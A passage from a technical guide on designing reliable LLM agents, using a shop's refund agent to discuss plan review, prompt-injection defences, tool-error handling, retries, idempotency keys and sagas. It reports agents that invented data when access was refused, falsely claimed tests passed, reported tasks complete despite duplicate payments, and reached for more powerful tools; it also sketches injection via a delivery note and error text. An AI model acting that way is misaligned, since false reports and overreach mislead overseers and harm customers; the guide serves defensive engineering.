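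Editing the plan had mixed effects. In the currency task, it raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. In an alarm-setting task, where the plan was already correct, success fell from 95% to 75% among participants who didn't supervise the individual actions. Across all six tasks, none of the four arrangements was clearly better than the others. Participants also couldn't change the plan once the agent had started, so anyone who noticed the missing currency exchange then couldn't add it.

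A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Of 717 cases with a high-quality plan, 235 still failed, and in about half of those the agent had filled in a wrong argument. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but the refund agent's staff should still review the exact call, even after accepting the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues found larger benefits with simulated users. Running on GPT-4o, Magentic-UI correctly answered 30.3% of 162 research questions on its own and 51.9% when a second model, which had a human-written solution plan for each question, played the user. The simulated user commented on plans, helped when asked and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The researchers call the gain a lower bound because real users can step in at any time. But few real users start with a written solution, so an ordinary reviewer may well add less.

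Plan review seems most useful for things that only the user knows. Participants in the Magentic-UI study often edited plans to add their own preferences, and the refund agent could ask whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. Reviewers shouldn't reject a plan just because they would have done the task differently. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), revised plans matched human plans less closely than the originals did, but agents completed more of their subgoals.

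### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A plan can also protect an agent from prompt injection if the model writes it before reading anything an attacker could have changed (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Suppose the delivery note on order 4417 contains a hidden instruction to cancel the customer's other orders. The plan has no cancellation step, so the harness won't run one, even if the model tries to follow the instruction. Unlike an attack classifier, this protection doesn't depend on how the instruction is worded.

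This pattern covers the choice of actions but not their contents. If a model writes the customer's email after reading the delivery note, the note can still influence the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, a system that extends the pattern, addresses this by labelling each value with where it came from and who may read it, then checking those labels before each call. The refund agent's harness could require the refund amount to come from the price field and the email address from the customer's account.

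The refund agent has a bigger gap, because its plan is based on the customer's message and the customer may be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend other patterns for a customer-service chatbot. In one, the model only picks from a list of permitted requests and never sees the results. In another, the model turns the customer's message into a request, and the harness then removes the message from the model's input so that it can't affect the reply. The fixed workflow for damaged goods is close to the first pattern, because the model only extracts an order number and a reason.

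How much flexibility an agent loses depends on its task. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an email assistant loses little, because the actions it should take rarely depend on what a stranger has written. A database assistant loses more, since it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. An assistant that organises files may not know which commands it needs until it has seen some results. Even a short list of approved commands can be dangerous, because an agent allowed to find and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive.

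A planner can recover some flexibility by writing branches in advance. The kettle plan could specify one route for an order with no earlier refund, another for a partial refund and a third that goes to staff. An attacker who can change a tool result can't add a new route but can still influence which one the agent takes, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls branch steering. Plans need many more branches in less predictable settings. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that roughly half of a plan's nodes were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt.

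Revising the plan conflicts with this defence. If the model rewrites the plan after reading the delivery note, the attacker's text can shape the new plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) therefore recommends keeping the plan unchanged during execution. A less rigid option is to let the planner see results only in a restricted form, such as a number or a code from a fixed list. For the partly refunded order, the planner needs only the amount, $35, and the reason code, neither of which can contain an instruction.

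### How revision goes wrong

An agent can replan so often that it abandons each plan before it can work. Ning and colleagues replayed two failed runs in which an agent was supposed to organise files. In both, the agent had written a replacement plan that would have completed the task, but a later revision interrupted it. Protecting the workflow from review for five calls reduced the model's output by 19.4%, with one fewer success across 20 runs. The refund agent could use a similar rule, with exceptions for failed steps and contradicted assumptions, and pass the case to staff after two revisions. The harness has to count the revisions, since the model may treat each new plan as the first.

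A plan can also drift from the original task through a series of reasonable revisions. In the web-agent study, when agents revised plans written in a formal planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, measured against human plans. Some of those steps were probably unnecessary, since the agents completed more subgoals. But if a revised plan leaves out reading the refund policy, the agent may pay a claim that the shop would refuse.

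Magentic-UI reduces this risk by giving the model the original task along with the latest plan each time it replans. The shop can go further by keeping a list of required steps outside the plan and rejecting any revision that omits one. For a refund, the list would include reading the order, reading the policy and getting any approval needed.

Finally, an agent may mark a step as done when it isn't. In Magentic-UI, a model decides whether each step is complete. Most tasks give it no independent signal of completion, but one set of web games displays a password only when the player succeeds. In those games, the agent kept trying until it had the password, and it replanned in 52.9% of them, about as often as it failed. Payments also provide an independent signal, so the harness should mark the refund step as done only when the payment service lists the right amount against the right order.

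## Choosing what to do after a tool call fails

Most failed calls don't need a new plan. If the order database drops a connection, a refund agent can read the order again and carry on. If the agent's account lacks permission, repeating the call won't help and the agent should stop. So the harness or the model has to notice the failure, work out what kind it is, and then repeat the call, correct it, stop or investigate.

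### Four kinds of failure

| Kind | Example for the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | `read_order` returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Fixable | `issue_refund` rejects the amount "eighty" because it needs a number | Correct the argument and call again |
| Permanent | The payment service refuses the agent's key | Stop and report the problem |
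| Unclear | `read_order` finds no order with that number | Investigate, for example by asking the customer to check the number |

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, wrote software that sorts errors into the same four kinds. It first looks for an explicit failure flag, such as the one in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If there is no flag, it looks for standard error texts at the start of the result. It then searches the error for known phrases. "Forbidden" marks a permanent error, "Too Many Requests" a transient one and "must not be empty" a fixable one. If phrases of more than one kind appear, permanent takes priority over transient, and transient over fixable. The software labels any other error unclear and gives the model no advice about it.

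Matching phrases works for only some error messages. On 1,176 messages that the developers hadn't seen when they wrote the rules, the software gave the right advice for 29.8%, no advice for 66.3% and the wrong advice for 3.9%. A team that writes its own tools can do better by having each tool return the kind of failure as a separate field.

The kind of failure also depends on the tool. A timeout on `read_order` is transient, but a timeout on `issue_refund` is unclear because the money may already have gone out, so the agent has to look up the payment before trying again.

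### Retries, waiting times and loops

Suppose `read_order` fails at random 30% of the time. Three tries all fail with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so an agent that tries up to three times succeeds 97.3% of the time. It makes 1.39 calls on average (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²), and allowing a fourth try would raise the success rate only to 99.2%. If the agent lacks permission to read orders, all three tries fail.

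The 97.3% depends on the failures being independent, which they aren't during an outage. If the database is down for ten seconds, three tries in the first second will all fail. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second and then four, and to add a small random delay so that hundreds of agents don't all retry at the same moment. If the service specifies a waiting time, the harness should use that instead. The harness can wait several minutes in an overnight job, but much less in a live chat with a customer.

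The harness should make these retries itself, without calling the model. This is cheaper, and models often don't retry when they should. In Woo and colleagues' first study, five of six open models retried a call after a transient error at most 37% of the time. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also usually reported a transient error instead of retrying.

Retries in different layers multiply. If the model calls a tool three times, the harness runs each call three times and the database library makes three tries per run, one failing read becomes 27 tries. The builder should choose one layer to handle retries and turn them off in the others. Several agent frameworks include retry features, such as a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues searched for controlled evaluations of these features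 and found none.

A limit on each call also does nothing about an outage that affects every customer. If the payment service has failed in 20 conversations in a row, the harness should stop calling it for a few minutes and send staff one alert. Engineers call this a circuit breaker.

A loop detector that looks for identical calls would miss most runs in which an agent repeatedly calls the same tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted a single fault in each of about 1,300 agent runs. Depending on the fault, 12.5% to 22.2% of the runs then included at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but only 0.8% to 1.8% included at least three consecutive calls with the same arguments.

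It makes more sense to count consecutive failures of a tool, whatever the arguments, than to count every call to it. Counting every call would also stop an agent that is reading five orders for one customer. A separate limit on the whole run can catch loops that produce no errors, but it shouldn't be too tight. When Kraishan stopped each run after 15 calls, 23.2% of the runs without a planted fault also reached the limit.

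Reasonable starting limits for the refund agent would be three tries for a read, two corrections for a rejected call and no repeats after a permission error. The shop can adjust them once it knows how many calls its successful runs take.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

When an automatic retry won't help, the model has to choose what to do next. It normally receives the error as the result of its tool call. Woo and colleagues tested whether the way the harness presents an error changes the model's behaviour. They compared five ways of presenting the same error, using 13 open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

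| Form | Failed call and error | Advice to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Advice in the result | Kept | One sentence after the error |
| Replaced by a note | Removed | Note, normally at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Replaced, with a new turn | Removed | Note in a new user turn |
| Kept, with a new turn | Kept | Note in a new user turn after the error |

The note listed the call, its arguments and the error, and then gave one sentence of advice. For a transient error, the advice was that the fault was temporary and the same call should now work. Software wrote the note, but it appeared where a user's message would.

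The first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as looking up a flight or a parcel. When a note with advice replaced the failed call, all six models made the right next call in at least 98% of cases after both transient and fixable errors. But Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after every permanent error. Even with "Do not call any tool again." added, it stopped in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call was kept and a new user message was put after it.

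The second study showed that Llama-3.1-8B needed both changes. It stopped after 98% of permanent errors when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note opened a new turn, but it never stopped when the failed call was missing, even with a new turn. Llama-3.3-70B already stopped in 95% of cases with the error unchanged, but in only 2% when the note replaced the call. It stopped in 100% when the call stayed and a new turn followed. It is unknown why these models need the failed call to stay in the conversation.

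Keeping the call and adding a new turn therefore did best overall. It beat replacing the call by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Without the two Llama models just described, the two methods were practically equal. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse keeping the call than replacing it.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into records of real coding sessions and tested one model from each size group. The best-performing form led to the right action in 55.6% of cases for the smaller model and 57.8% for the larger. Replacing the call gave 51.1% and 45.6%, and the difference between the two forms was statistically significant only for the larger model. Leaving the error unchanged was 34.4 points worse than the best-performing form for both models. Having a note matters much more than which of the two notes is used, except for a model that stops only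 when the failed call is in its context.

### Results on whole tasks

A better next step doesn't always lead to a finished task. For their third study, Woo and colleagues built the best-performing form into the software that runs the model, which then had to detect and classify the errors by itself. They tested it on ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of planted tool faults. On tasks with an error message, success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

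Most of the gain was on tasks with transient errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from passing 3% of those tasks to 43%. For permanent errors, the test counted a run as successful if the model stopped calling tools, so a pass there doesn't mean the user got what they wanted.

A client program that gave the model the exact type of each fault did better still, by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger. It put its advice in the tool result, which was the weaker position in the earlier studies, so correct classification seems to matter more than placement. This result is the best argument for having tools return the type of failure themselves.

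The new form had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of 24 longer tasks. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Loud/Quiet compares the final state of the whole task with a reference, and correcting one step may not change the result. The software also classified missing-tool errors as unclear, so it gave no advice for one of the three kinds of error message.

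In a small coding test, an agent had to fetch data, write a result file and pass a set of tests. When the data service refused access, the agent could write the file only by inventing the data. Without the recovery software, Qwen3-8B invented a result in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. With it, neither did, and the agent made one request and then reported the problem in all 12 runs. When errors were temporary, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the software instead of three, but Qwen3-8B passed two instead of three.

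Woo and colleagues tested no frontier model, so a builder using one can't assume gains of this size. Still, strong models can evidently benefit from being told what to do after an error. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose prompt about tool failures also outlined how to recover. On tasks with a temporary error message, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost its rate without any fault, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 59.8% to 65.3%.

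The best-performing form has a security problem that Woo and colleagues mention but didn't test. It copies the error text into a user turn, where the model gives instructions more weight, so an attacker who controls a tool's error text could give the agent instructions. The refund agent's harness should write the note from its own list of error codes and leave the tool's text in the tool result.

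### What the error message should contain

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested four kinds of feedback in 50 short text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and software ran the plan and reported any invalid command. The model had four attempts per game.

| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
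|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| The command and its position in the plan | 18 | 9 |
| Command, position and allowed alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in named fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from including the allowed alternatives in the feedback, and the format hardly mattered. Extra attempts did not make up for leaving the alternatives out. In a subset of 15 games with only the original error as feedback, Qwen won four and Llama won two, whether they had four, six or eight attempts. With the alternatives and eight attempts, Qwen won 12 and Llama won 11.

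If the refund agent sends the reason code "broken", the tool could reply that the code is invalid and list the options "damaged", "late" and "wrong item". The model might then pick an option that is accepted but isn't true, so the message should also include an instruction to ask the customer if none fits. An error message that lists alternative tools shouldn't suggest more powerful ones, because agents in Yang and colleagues' tests often turned to those after ordinary tools failed.

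Very small models have a different problem, which is that seeing a call fail can make them more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the models put a 6% probability on the faulty one before trying it and 54% after the harness had recorded the failed call and its error. About 83% of the increase came from having the text of the call in the conversation, which the models tended to copy. Rewording the error made almost no difference.

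Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it | 31% | 42% |
| Kept it and told the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced it with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted it | 80% | 33% |
| Kept it but blocked the model from writing the same text | 8% | 42% |

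Deleting the failed call was worst because it returned the conversation to the state that had produced the mistake. The model always chose its most likely output, so it wrote the same call again. Blocking the text stopped most repeats but didn't help the model complete more tasks. The instruction not to repeat raised completion, but the drop in repeats was small enough to be due to chance, and Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation for the gain.

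Model size probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the advice to keep the failed call. Woo and colleagues made the same measurement on their larger models and found that a record of the failure usually made the call less likely, with the opposite effect in only about 12% of cases. A builder using a large model should keep the failed call in the conversation, while one using a very small model should test replacing it with a description.

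### Wrong data without an error

In a silent failure, a tool returns wrong data in the expected format. No error appears, so neither the retry rules nor the advice above applies. In Kraishan's experiment, the source of the figures given earlier, agents reported a fault 91% of the time when they received an error message and 59% of the time when they received a plausible wrong value. The second figure is less impressive because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

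Asking the model to be careful had mixed results. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The models reported wrong values about as often as before (59.6%, compared with 60.6%). Models with extra reasoning detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

The longer warning that Zhu and colleagues wrote helped, but a large gap remained. Across nine models given that warning, agents recovered from an average of 81% of temporary error messages but only about 28% of temporary wrong values. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of error messages and 18% of wrong values. Larger models may not close the gap soon. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery.

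A silent failure can stay hidden for weeks in a live system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 such failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, while the automated tests kept passing during most of them. That share could differ elsewhere, since this was one system with one human operator.

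Ordinary code can catch some wrong values before the model uses them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived rules from records of normal tool results and from public data, then checked each new result against them. The refund agent could use the same types of rule on `read_order`:

| Type of rule | Check on the order record |
|---|---|
| A field repeats the request | The order number is 4417 |
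| A number is positive | The price is above zero |
| A value comes from a known list | The status is "shipped", "delivered" or another valid status |
| Amounts agree | The item prices add up to the order total |
| Dates are in order | The delivery date isn't before the order date |

When a tool result broke a rule, the monitor left the result in place and attached a receipt that named the broken rule and listed tools the agent could use next. On ToolMaze tasks with wrong values, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, a receipt without the list of tools was no better than no receipt, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. As in Ray and Goyal's games, the models benefited most from learning what they could do next.

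Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried the receipts in τ-bench's simulated shop, where task completion rose by 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Most of the gain came from orders with an impossible status. When the amounts on an order didn't add up, the first model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the receipt, since it could often finish the task despite the fault.

The rules did well partly because most of the planted faults were of types that rules can describe. The monitor caught only about 46% of faults modelled on Wu's incidents. It caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values but only six of 27 hidden in plausible text. If the order database lists the kettle at $60 and the total is also $60, every rule in the table passes. The harness can catch this by comparing the total with the payment service's record of the original charge, which doesn't depend on the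 order database.

When errors are rare, most of a monitor's warnings can be false. In one audit, the monitor flagged 79.6% of wrong results and 1.39% of correct ones. At those rates, if one result in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 results would produce about eight true warnings and 139 false ones. The agent should therefore start with a quick check, such as rereading the record and consulting a second source. If the two still disagree, the agent can hand the case to staff.

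### When to hand over and what to include

OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's retries or actions and involving a person when it exceeds the limit. Some failures should go to a person immediately, such as when the refund agent gets a permission error or can't find out whether a payment went through.

The harness should take the facts for the hand-over from its own log and the shop's records, because the model's summary may be wrong. In the coding test without the recovery software, one agent claimed in its final message that the tests had passed after it added an authorisation header. Two others reported the access error but left behind a file of invented results. Several of Wu's incidents also lasted longer because the alert that reached a person didn't include the cause.

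Suppose staff have approved the $80 kettle refund but the payment service refuses the agent's key. The hand-over could read:

- **Request:** $80 refund for a cracked kettle, order 4417
- **Confirmed by records:** delivered six days ago, no earlier refund, full refund allowed for damaged goods
- **Customer's claim:** the kettle arrived cracked
- **Completed:** staff approved $80 at 13:55; no refund or email has gone out
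- **Failed:** `issue_refund` at 14:02, one attempt, "key not authorised for refunds"
- **Outcome unknown:** none
- **Needed:** pay the refund by hand and have the key corrected
- **Customer has been told:** a colleague will reply by tomorrow

If the call had timed out instead, the refund would belong under "outcome unknown", and staff would need to check the payment service before paying.

The same faulty key will stop every other refund, so the harness should group those cases under one alert instead of sending staff 200 separate reports. It also needs another way to reach staff if `hand_to_staff` fails, such as writing the case directly to a queue that somebody checks. Once staff have the case, the harness should block the agent from issuing refunds on that order, so the agent and a staff member don't both pay the customer.

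## Undoing actions, resuming work and avoiding duplicates

Staff have approved the $80 kettle refund and the harness has sent it to the payment service, but the call times out after 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived. The service may have paid the refund, but the confirmation got lost. Or the service may still be processing the request and will pay in a minute. All three cases produce the same timeout, so the agent can't tell from the error whether the money has moved.

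### Repeating a refund safely

Repeating the request without checking, known as a blind retry, can therefore pay the customer twice. Some payment services refuse to refund more than the original payment, which would block a second $80 refund. But they would still allow a $35 partial refund on the same order to go out twice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to the request. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without paying again. This makes the refund an idempotent operation, which has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each response to a timeout does in the three cases. For the kettle, the results would be:

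| What happened to the first request | Repeat with the same key | Repeat with a new key or none | Don't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | One refund | One refund | No refund |
| It is still running | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |
| It finished, but the reply got lost | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |

Only a repeat with the same key is right in every row. A safe procedure for the harness is therefore:

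1. Before sending anything, create a key and save it with the order number, amount and card.
2. Send the key with the first request.
3. After a timeout, look up the refund at the payment service. If it has gone through, record it and carry on.
4. If the lookup finds nothing, repeat the request with the same key and the same amount.
5. If the service doesn't accept keys, repeat the request only if the service can confirm that the first one ended without paying. "Not found" doesn't confirm this, because the request may still be running.
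6. If the service offers neither keys nor that confirmation, stop and hand the case to staff with the outcome marked as unknown.

The first request needs an idempotency key too. If the harness adds one only when it retries, the service has no earlier key to match it against.

### Keeping the key the same

A key must stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ for each new refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. If the rounded time changes before a retry, the retry gets a new key and the customer may be refunded twice.

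Leaving the time out of the key can cause the opposite error. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes keys from selected arguments and, by default, returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. Suppose the shop owes a customer two separate $20 refunds on one order. If the key covers only the order and the amount, the second request returns the first confirmation without paying the second refund.

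The harness can avoid both errors by creating one key for each approved refund. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarded commits, for example, the key comes from the approval record.

Keys also expire. If the payment service keeps them for 24 hours, a refund that timed out on Friday is no longer protected against duplication on Monday. The harness should then repeat the refund only if the service confirms that the first request ended without paying.

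The harness should manage the key itself, because a model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout, with reasoning turned off. When the prompt labelled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11 and left 19 unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, but a builder can avoid the risk with any model by never showing it a key.

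### How often agents duplicate actions

The most detailed measurements come from Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which Woo and colleagues cite as evidence that blind retries duplicate writes. Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, and recorded every effect. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once. Refunds in this simulation were safe to repeat, so the duplicate payments were second charges.

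| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, six frontier models |
|---|---|
| The action went through, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action went through, but the service returned a server error | 8% |
| The request was still running when the call timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When a reply was lost, the frontier models did well because they looked up the outcome before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those cases. Looking up the outcome doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still running, because the lookup finds nothing, so the agent sends a second request and both go through. If the network delivers a request twice, there is no error, so only an idempotency key on the first attempt can help.

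Li also proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates when a request may still be running. Suppose an agent issues a refund again if the first hasn't appeared after ten minutes. It needs some time limit, because otherwise a customer whose request was lost would never be paid. But if the original request takes longer than ten minutes, the agent can't tell it from a lost one when the limit expires. It issues a second refund, and the original later goes through too.

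Waiting does work if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. Li compared several waiting times with keys, using four models:

| What the agent or harness did | Completed exactly once, 90-second delay | Completed exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decided for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waited 5 minutes, then checked | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
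| Harness waited an hour, then checked | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Service accepted a key for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. A harness that attaches the keys itself would prevent both mistakes.

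When Li added automatic retries of the kind many client libraries include, the share of runs that completed everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model saw the timeout. The shop should turn off such retries for any payment request that has no key.

Telling the agent that the harness will verify the outcome before any repeat can also backfire. When Li tested this with requests that were still running, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The harness should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that a check will settle it.

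In tests with lost replies, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about keys. Plain retries by the harness caused duplicates in 53% of runs with two small Llama models and in 66% with the stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sending keys helped little at first, because the services recognised them in only three of the 12 tasks. The two commercial models recovered in 33% of the runs they could complete without a fault. When the researchers made every service recognise keys, that figure rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. A builder who adds keys to the harness should therefore check that the payment service recognises them.

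The shop also needs its own way to find duplicates, because in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Comparing the payment service's list of refunds with the approval records each day would find second payments that the agent didn't mention.

### Resuming a run after a pause or crash

The harness can also cause duplicates when it restarts a run. Agents often stop partway because a person must approve something or the process crashes. Durable execution means saving progress at set points so the run can continue without starting over. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. For the refund agent, a checkpoint would include the conversation, the results of finished tool calls, the pending refund and its key.

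Resuming from a checkpoint usually means running some code again. LangGraph, a library from LangChain, divides an agent into steps called nodes. According to LangChain, a resumed run starts again at the beginning of the node that paused, even if the pause came at the end. Consider this node:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], "We are reviewing your refund.")
    answer = interrupt({"order": 4417, "amount": 80})
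    if answer == "approve":
        issue_refund(4417, 80, key=state["refund_key"])
```

The first run sends the email and pauses at `interrupt`. When staff approve the refund, LangGraph reruns the function from the start, which emails the customer again before issuing the refund. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node. It also advises rereading outside data after a long pause, as the refund agent's approval step does with the order.

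In a post on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained about having to split nodes in two so that the work before a pause would run only once, and called this "ceremony forced by the runtime".

Temporal, a platform for long-running jobs, records the result of each outside action, which it calls an activity. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that a replay doesn't repeat completed activities. But Temporal records an activity only when it returns or fails, so if a payment goes through and the process crashes before reporting back, Temporal runs the payment again. Mistral AI similarly warns that its workflow product may retry an activity that timed out after doing part of its work.

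Amazon's durable functions restart from the top of the program each time they resume, according to AWS's *Determinism during replay*. Finished steps return their saved results, but any code outside a step runs again.

| Framework | Where a resumed run starts | What it doesn't repeat | What may run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The beginning of the node that stopped | Finished nodes and tasks | Code before a pause, and a task that failed partway |
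| Temporal | A replay of the recorded workflow | Completed activities | An activity that never reported back |
| AWS durable functions | The top of the function | Completed steps | Code outside a step |

If a developer switches off Temporal's retries for an activity, it runs at most once instead of at least once, according to a forum answer, *Execution Guarantees of Activities*. The kettle refund might then never be issued, whereas with retries it might be issued twice. Keeping the retries and using an idempotency key avoids both problems.

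The key has to survive the restart, though. If the program creates a random key outside a saved step, each replay produces a different one, and the payment service treats the repeat as a new refund. The harness also has to save the model's reply, because if it calls the model again after a crash, the new reply may contain a different refund amount.

LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when LangGraph saves a run's progress. The fastest saves only when a run ends or pauses, so a crash loses everything since the last save. Another saves in the background while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing a checkpoint. The slowest finishes each save before starting the next step. The refund agent should use the slowest setting, since losing the record of a payment is much worse than a short delay.

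### Sagas and compensating actions

Idempotency keys protect a single call, but a job with several changes can stop halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four such jobs, including a database change and a cloud deployment. Neither plain retries nor keys recovered any runs. Checking the current state before retrying recovered 26% of runs, all cloud deployments, where the check found the new service already running and the job could move on. In a task using the version-control program Git, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that made later attempts fail.

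A job like this needs a planned way to undo each step. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long database jobs. A saga divides a job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action, a new action that offsets the step's effects. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel order 4502, a $60 toaster that hasn't shipped. Staff approve the cancellation and the refund. In this shop, cancelling an order doesn't return the money automatically, so the job has three steps.

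| Step | Compensating action | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel the order | Reinstate the order | Stop, since nothing has changed |
| 2. Refund $60 | None the agent can take, since it would mean charging the customer again | Reinstate the order |
| 3. Email the customer | None, although a second email can correct the first | Send the email again and leave the refund alone |

The cancellation comes first because the shop can reverse it. If the refund came first and the cancellation then failed because the toaster had just shipped, the customer would have both the money and the toaster.

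The email comes last because it can't be unsent. If it went out first and the payment service then rejected the refund, the customer would have a message promising money they wouldn't receive.

Once the refund has gone out, the harness must finish the job rather than undo it. A failed email doesn't justify taking the money back, so the harness keeps retrying the email and eventually notifies staff to contact the customer.

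The harness must also confirm that a step has failed before it compensates for the earlier ones. If the refund times out and the harness reinstates the order, the refund may still go through, and the customer would receive both the goods and the money. The harness should first use the refund's key to determine its outcome.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, their system cancels the other bookings in reverse order of dependency and discards the unsent email. Even a successful compensating action can leave a cost, such as a hotel cancellation fee.

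### Experiments with undo and transactions

Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Among the better-known proposals, GoEX (2024) argues for undo and for confining the damage an agent can do, and SagaLLM (2025) gives the steps of an agent's plan compensating actions.

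More recent designs treat a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or leave no lasting effect. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), for example, requires the system to reverse or compensate for a task's intermediate effects if the task doesn't meet its conditions.

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, which handles each tool according to whether its effects are reversible. It makes a hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the transaction fails. It holds an email in a queue until the whole transaction has succeeded, and sends the agent a reply that the email is queued.

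To test this, they ran 500 jobs that had to be abandoned, for reasons such as a failed tool, outdated information or a timeout, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

| Recovery method | Emails sent in error, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, email held until the transaction succeeds | 0 |
| Atomix, email in the wrong category | 300 |

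Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods also sent no emails in error once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. This suggests that the protection comes from holding the email, which a team could do without adopting Atomix. The last row shows that a builder who marks `send_email` as reversible loses most of the protection.

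The saga did badly because its emails went out as soon as the agent called the tool. Sending the email last should prevent many of these errors, but the agent chooses the order of its calls, so the harness has to enforce that order.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 and making 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes, and returning to a checkpoint completed 53%, a difference of one task. Six other methods, including the saga, completed between 0% and 7%. Real tools fail much less often, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods. They suggest that checkpoints can work about as well as full transactions for recovering from failed calls, but the email test shows that checkpoints don't stop messages from going out too early.

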